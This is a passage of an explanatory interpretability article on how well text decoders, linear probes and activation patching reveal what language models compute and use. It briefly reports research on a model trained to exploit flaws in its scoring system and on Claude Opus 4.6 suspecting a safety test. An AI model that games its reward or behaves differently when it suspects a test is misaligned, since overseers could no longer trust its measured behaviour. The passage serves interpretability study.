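| Share of the words present that it stated (recall) | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Making the words easier to read from the vectors helped the text decoder a great deal, but it still missed 71 per cent of them. The vector did not cause most of these omissions. At the same recall, about 80 per cent of the words reported by a linear probe on the same activation vectors were correct, compared with 44 to 63 per cent for different versions of the text decoder. The version in the table stated about 112 words correctly and 140 falsely, while a probe that found as many correct words would have made only about 28 false reports.

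Some information is lost even later, between the decoder's activations and its text. After Dingeto improved how the decoder receives the vector, a linear readout recovered the words with a score of about 0.8 from the decoder's internal state just before it began to write. But the precision of the text stayed between 0.56 and 0.63. A decoder six times as large didn't help, and neither did rewarding true statements directly. Dingeto suspects that the loss comes from turning many overlapping features into a sequence of words, although the experiments don't isolate this cause.

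The same numbers can be used to roughly compare mentions with omissions. Across the 25,600 combinations of 64 words and 400 positions, the word was present in about 1.5 per cent of cases. That share rose to 44 per cent when the decoder mentioned the word and fell only to about 1.1 per cent when it didn't. A mention was therefore fairly informative, even though more than half of the mentions were false, while an omission barely changed the likelihood that the word was present.

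Omissions also depend on which vector the decoder reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system. Descriptions of vectors from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a safety test, yet the descriptions of vectors at neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. The decoder may have missed it, or the model may not have represented it at those tokens.

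An omission is strong evidence of absence only if the decoder has high recall for the same kind of content in similar vectors. Suppose a feature is as likely to be present as absent, and the decoder rarely reports features that aren't there. An omission then lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent if recall is 0.29, and to about 5 per cent if recall is 0.95. For open-ended descriptions of large models, nobody knows the recall, because measuring it would require a list of everything the vector contains. When a particular feature matters, testing for it directly with a probe is safer.

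## Testing whether a decoded value was computed, copied or used

A probe for one value misses less than a text decoder does, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the value is absent. A successful probe may be reading copies of the inputs, or a value that the network doesn't use at that token. Shalev Merin developed a set of tests to separate these cases and tried each test in settings where the correct answer was known in advance.

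### When a probe fails

Shalev Merin's digit experiment used *minimal pairs*, prompts that are identical except for one token. Subtracting the average over ten versions of a question let a probe at the last token identify the changed digit, on average, at least 79 per cent of the time in every model, while an ordinary probe was right at most 27 per cent of the time.

The subtraction helps because the activation vector is roughly a sum, x = q + s, where q depends on the question and s on the digit. All ten versions share q, so subtracting their average removes it. An ordinary probe has to decode s while q varies widely between questions. Even along the directions that encode the digit, s accounts for at most a few per cent of the variation.

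The digit seems hard to read because its contribution is small, and not because its directions are unusually crowded. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, swapping in one of ten random words instead of a digit changed the vector along equally busy directions, but by much more. An ordinary probe identified the word 24 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for the digit. (In one of the larger models the words also landed on quieter directions, so crowding may matter there too.)

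Even with about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 31 per cent in one large model. In another, Qwen2.5-7B, it reached only 52 per cent in the last layer and at most 29 per cent in any other layer. Minimal pairs gave 79 and 86 per cent on the same test questions.

The minimal-pair probe shows only that the digit is present. It isn't a practical decoder, because it needs other versions of the question. The gap between it and an ordinary probe also depends on how much the prompts vary. With bare questions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe at the last token identified the last digits of both numbers at least 96 per cent of the time. So when a probe has to work on new kinds of question, its failure is especially weak evidence that the digit is absent.

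### When a probe succeeds

Shalev Merin also added an irrelevant sentence to the questions, about a nearby park with 43 red benches, and varied the colour. The minimal-pair probe read the colour correctly at the last token at least 99 per cent of the time. Since even this irrelevant detail reaches the last token, the numbers in the problem surely do too, and a probe trained to find their sum may be adding them up itself.

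Earlier work on probe controls mostly addressed a related worry, that a probe might learn its task by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training relates to these labels, so the probe can only memorise them. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, the results were as follows:

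| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the more complex one could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. In the same language model, parts of speech were slightly easier to read from the first layer than from the second, but selectivity was higher in the second, at 31.4.

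Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task gives each word the same label in every context, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task simply memorises the labels, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a good control. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the correct labels, which directly penalises a complicated probe.

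None of these controls detects copies, because a simple, selective probe can still add two copied numbers. The closest forerunner of Shalev Merin's approach is *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which trains one probe on a baseline, such as the word's embedding, and another on the baseline together with the activation vector. The difference in performance measures what the vector adds. Conditional probing showed that in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa, the only part-of-speech information that fades is what was already available from the word's embedding. Part-of-speech information as a whole had previously seemed to fade in those layers.

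### A pair of prompts

A word problem can illustrate the tests for computed values. Maya has 58 stickers, her friend either gives her 13 more or takes 13 away, and she then uses 21 on a card. The model has to say how many are left.

| | Friend gave 13 | Friend took 13 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 58 + 13 = 71 | 58 − 13 = 45 |
| Answer | 71 − 21 = 50 | 45 − 21 = 24 |

Shalev Merin used problems of this form with many different numbers and objects. Each problem has three numbers, a, b and c, and the model writes only the answer. Does an activation vector contain the result of the first step, a + b or a − b, as a separate value?

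#### The copy ceiling

The *copy ceiling* is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on a table that contains only the input digits. It is the best score possible from copies alone, because a linear probe on separate copies can only add one contribution from each. A probe on the activation vector has to beat this ceiling before its success is evidence that the model computed the value.

The probes predict the remainder after dividing by 5 instead of the last digit, because a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even. A vector that recorded only whether the result was even would therefore make the last digits of both partly readable.

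Beating the ceiling shows that the network has combined the inputs somehow, but not necessarily by computing a + b, because some combinations make sums, differences and many other functions readable at once.

#### The operation swap

If the network computes the first step, a + b should stand out when the friend gives stickers and a − b when the friend takes them. The test first removes the copies, and here also the answer, by regression. It then measures what share of the remaining variance each candidate explains. For Ouro-1.4B, a model discussed below, the shares were:

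| | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gave stickers | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Friend took stickers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed value leads by 0.2 points in the first row and by 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.45. If the network favoured differences on every problem, that preference would raise one lead and lower the other by the same amount, so averaging cancels it. Dividing the average lead by the average share of the needed values, 0.7, gives a ratio of about 0.63 (using unrounded figures).

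#### Synthetic mixtures

Shalev Merin chose the threshold for this ratio by generating 420 artificial sets of activation vectors. They contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture, such as products of random codes, but no separate term for the first step. The largest ratio among them was 0.19. The test requires a ratio of at least 0.30, with both leads positive, and none of another 420 artificial sets passed it. The test protects against the simulated kinds of mixture, but a real network might mix its inputs in other ways.

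### Testing use by replacing part of a vector

A value can pass all these tests and still have no effect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task, yet in one type of network a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 82 per cent accuracy, the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the network started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

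*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activation vectors and observing how the model's behaviour changed. The paper found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

The directions a probe relies on can also differ from the ones the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how much they mattered to a truthfulness probe and by how much they mattered to the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features that appeared in both flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts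 in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for relations between categories and their members. Linear probes could read these relations in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions only weakly controlled which words the model predicted.

Shalev Merin's test for use is *activation replacement*, usually called activation patching. It runs the model on two prompts, takes the part of one activation vector that lies along the candidate's directions, and puts the corresponding part of the other vector in its place:

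x → x + P(x′ − x)

Here x′ is the vector from the other prompt, and P keeps only the component along the chosen directions.

In the original problem, 58 + 13 − 21 = 50, the first step gives 71. In a second problem, 58 + 15 − 21 = 52, it gives 73. If the model uses this value, replacing 71 with 73 in the original problem should change the last digit of the answer from 0 to 2. To rule out that the replacement carries over a finished answer, one can use 58 + 15 − 23 = 50 as the second problem instead. Both problems then have the answer 50, but subtracting the original 21 from 73 still gives 52.

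Two comparisons are needed to interpret the result. Replacing the whole vector should change the answer. If it doesn't, nothing at that token matters at that stage. Replacing random directions should not change the answer. A value counts as used if replacing its directions changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing random ones does, and as unused if the upper confidence limit of this difference is below 2 points. Most results in between are labeled "unclear".

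#### Two ways a replacement can mislead

The candidate's directions may overlap with those of a copied input, so the replacement may work by changing the copy. To prevent this, the later experiments first remove the copy's directions from the candidate's. In one arithmetic task, replacing the directions for an intermediate value changed that value in the model's written reasoning in 30 per cent of pairs. This fell to 2 per cent when the copied digit's directions were removed first.

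*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another danger. Suppose an input v produces the activation vector (v, 0, v), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies with v but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output, so only the third carries v to the output.

We can now replace only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) in the vector for an input of 1, which is (1, 0, 1), with the component from the vector for an input of 3, which is (3, 0, 3). The result is (2, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 3, as it would if this direction carried the value that the network uses, but the third entry hasn't changed. Instead, the replacement has set the second entry, which is normally 0, to 1. One of their checks is to remove the part of the direction that has no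 effect on the output and repeat the replacement. This leaves only the second entry, which is 0 for both inputs, so the replacement no longer changes the output.

### Checking the tests where the answer is known

A test that never detects anything would also raise no false alarms, so Shalev Merin ran *positive controls*, tasks in which the model certainly computes or uses the value. In one, Qwen2.5-7B has to find a sub-answer *b* and use it to get *a*, and it writes something like "b = 5, a = 6".

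The first version of the operation swap compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference, and it failed. It should have easily detected b one token before the model writes it, but it returned "unclear". At that point, probes could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so accuracy couldn't distinguish the correct combination. The version based on shares of variance doesn't have this ceiling. Shalev Merin set its rules before trying it on two new controls, and it passed in Qwen2.5-7B and in Mistral-7B.

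The replacement test worked in the same task. Replacing b's directions one token before the model writes b changed the written value in 61 per cent of pairs. Replacing them at the digit where b is written changed a, which the model writes four tokens later, in 81 per cent. Both are easy cases, since b is the next token in the first and the current token in the second.

As a harder case, Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on a task that requires an intermediate value that never appears in the text and matters only eight tokens later. The replacement test detected the value in all five and gave no false positives in networks that didn't need it. The operation swap also detected it in all five, but gave positive results at all the other tokens tested. At the filler tokens in between, a separate decoder could read the value, but the networks didn't use it there. A positive swap is therefore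 evidence that a value is present, but not that the network uses it. The swap also gave one false positive in 270 artificial sets designed for this task.

### A country that is readable where the model doesn't use it

The clearest result comes from the questions about capitals mentioned at the beginning. Qwen2.5-7B answers prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" without writing the country's name.

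Shalev Merin ran the replacement test on 1,038 cities in 25 countries. For each city, Merin replaced the directions that represent its country with those from a prompt about a city in another country, then checked whether the model now named that other country's capital.

| | City's last token | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the country's directions | 79% | 0% |
| Replacing the whole vector | 85% | 0% |
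| Replacing random directions | 0% | 0% |

The model uses the country at the city's token. From layer 12 onward, the country can also be decoded from the last token's vector at least 92 per cent of the time, but nothing in that vector affected the answer in the layers tested. Decoding the country at the last token therefore doesn't show that the model uses it there.

Copies of the city's name don't explain the 79 per cent, because replacing their directions had no effect. Swapping in another city from the same country left the answer unchanged, as it should. The result also agrees with *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It found that models identify the performer in early layers and the spouse only in later ones. This may sometimes be too late, because the later layers may no longer contain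 the necessary knowledge.

This shows that the replacement test can detect an unwritten value in an ordinary language model. But the country is a strong signal, and removing the copy's directions left 99 per cent of that signal intact. The test has not been shown to detect faint values as well in such models.

### Does a looped model compute the first step?

Ouro-1.4B is a *looped* model, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly, in this case up to four times, before it produces a token. One hope for such models is that the extra passes work as a hidden chain of thought. Ouro's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 6.5 per cent after one pass to 23 per cent after four. Most of the gain came with the second pass, which also improved results on tests without arithmetic, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model computes intermediate steps.

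The sticker problems test this directly. Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, a probe could read a + b with accuracy about 21 percentage points above the copy ceiling. The operation swap test was also positive, with the ratio of 0.63 calculated above. Shalev Merin repeated the test without carrying and borrowing, since the tens digit depends on them. The ratio was then 0.57, and none of the 270 artificial sets built for this design exceeded the threshold of 0.25.

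However, the needed value explains less than 1 per cent of the remaining variance, compared with 11 to 15 per cent in the positive controls. The signal is also ambiguous. If the model had found the answer 50 in some other way and the vector also held a copy of 21, adding the two would give 71. No probe can distinguish this from a first step that the model computed, because a + b and the answer plus c are the same number.

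It is unresolved whether Ouro uses the decoded value of a + b. Replacing the answer's directions after each of the first three passes changed the written digit in 91 per cent of pairs. Replacing those for a + b did so in about 4 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for random directions. Under the rule fixed in advance, which compared a + b with a − b, the value was classed as "not used". Later tests showed that this comparison is weak, because in the small transformers the directions for the wrong sign changed the answer about as often as those for the right one. If a + b is compared only with random directions, the result is "unclear".

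A running total might also sit at the end of the sentence about the friend, before the model reads the last number. The swap gave an unclear result there, and replacing the whole vectors at the end of that sentence changed almost no answers. Replacing the vector at the token for b changed 91 per cent of answers. The model seems to go back to the original number when it needs it, so this experiment can't show whether a total forms at the end of the sentence.

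### Do models find sub-answers before they write them?

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked when a model that writes out its reasoning arrives at its results. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate linear probe for every token position and layer. They counted a value as found once a probe could read it more than 90 per cent of the time.

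Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, probes could read the sub-answer B at most 50.5 per cent of the time and the answer A at most 17.9 per cent. During the reasoning, both figures rose to at least 97 per cent. The other eight models behaved similarly. Kudo and colleagues also replaced activation vectors in blocks. Replacing vectors in the written reasoning changed the final answer, but replacing vectors in the question had little effect. They concluded that models compute sub-answers and answers while writing.

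The replacements are good evidence of what the final answer depends on. The failed probes are weaker evidence that the model computed nothing earlier, for the reason the digit experiment illustrates. Shalev Merin therefore applied the new tests to the same kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B.

#### With written reasoning

The ordinary probe scored somewhat higher than before, at 64 per cent for the sub-answer and 32 per cent for the answer. Combination of the inputs exceeded the copy ceiling by 12 to 38 percentage points at both positions tested before the reasoning. The operation swap gave unclear results at both positions.

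In the original format, the written reasoning repeats the equation for B, so the model can compute the sub-answer from that text. In a small check with 40 pairs, replacing whole vectors in the question never changed the written value. In a shorter format without the repeated equation, replacing the whole vector at the end of B's equation changed the written sub-answer in 96 per cent of pairs, but so did replacing only the directions of the copied digit. Replacing the sub-answer's own directions, without the copy, changed it in 2 per cent. The tests can't show whether the model has the sub-answer before it starts to write.

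#### Without written reasoning

The model solved 69 per cent of the problems when it had to answer at once. At the last token of the question, a probe could decode the sub-answer up to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole vector at that token didn't change the model's answer.

The first test of whether the model used the sub-answer at other tokens was inconclusive. Removing the directions of both the copies and the answer left only 35 to 54 per cent of the sub-answer's directions. In the small transformers, a similar procedure that kept about a third of a value's directions missed values that the networks certainly used. So Shalev Merin replaced whole vectors after every layer, at all five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer.

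Suppose the two problems are 1 + (3 + 2) and 2 + (3 + 1). Both answers are 6, but the sub-answers are 5 and 4. If those five tokens carry the sub-answer forward, the replacement in the first problem should produce 1 + 4 = 5. Another version of the test used two problems with the same first number but different answers, to see whether the model gave the other problem's answer.

| Vectors replaced | Predicted answer, equal answers | Predicted answer, different answers |
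|---|---|---|
| The input number that differs | 88–90% | over 99% |
| The five tokens in between | 0.2–0.3% | 8% |
| "=" alone | at most 2%, in a pilot | 5–6% |

The middle row for equal answers is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry the sub-answer on its own past its equation, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues. The 8 per cent for different answers is above zero but below the 10 per cent bar, so that result is "unclear". It could come from a finished answer, or from inputs that the model holds together with the first number. Shalev Merin added an analysis after seeing the results and found that most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. A weak early form of the answer therefore remains possible.

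The model seems to assemble the answers to these problems in its late layers. Replacing the vectors for the input numbers stopped having much effect only after layer 23 of 28. The model might also look up a memorised answer for the three digits together, without computing the sub-answer separately.

The re-test covers one of the nine models and one type of problem, with single digits and only questions that the model answered correctly.

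### Counts that don't reach the answer

When a model counts, the value can also be easy to read at a token where the model doesn't use it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan asked six open-weight models how many identical items a sequence contained. Within the range where a model usually counted correctly, rounding a linear readout from an early layer gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time.

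Dai and Fan then changed the count coordinate at the last token of the prompt, the position of the vector along the direction the readout uses. The answer stayed the same in almost every case, even when the change was more than half as large as the real difference between two counts. They also transplanted final-layer vectors from prompts with a different count:

- The whole vector transferred the other answer's first token in all 20 trials for each model.
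- The whole vector with its count coordinate set back to the original value transferred it just as well.
- The count coordinate alone never transferred it.

The coordinate makes up only 3 to 9 per cent of the squared difference between two such vectors, so the second transplant is nearly the same as the first. The experiment shows that this coordinate doesn't carry the answer at the last token. The answer is in directions that the models also use to output numbers they have copied or looked up.

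The models may still use the count elsewhere. Shifting the count directions at every *item* position changed the answer in three of the six models. In those models, as with the city and its country, the answer depends on the information at the tokens where it accumulates, even though a probe can also read it at the end.

A probe can decode the correct count even when the model's answer is wrong. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examined seven models' mistakes in counting the words in a list. When the models answered incorrectly, a probe at the answer position still found the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for always guessing the most common count. The probe failed on counts outside its training range, so it may depend on a code that works only for a limited range of numbers.

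*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced each such wrong answer to a single block of neurons 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network, which wrote the same number however long the list was. Switching off one of the blocks involved changed the wrong answer from 8 to 16 for longer lists, but the correct answer, 10, never appeared. Removing the interfering block doesn't seem to be enough to make the model use a count that a probe can read.
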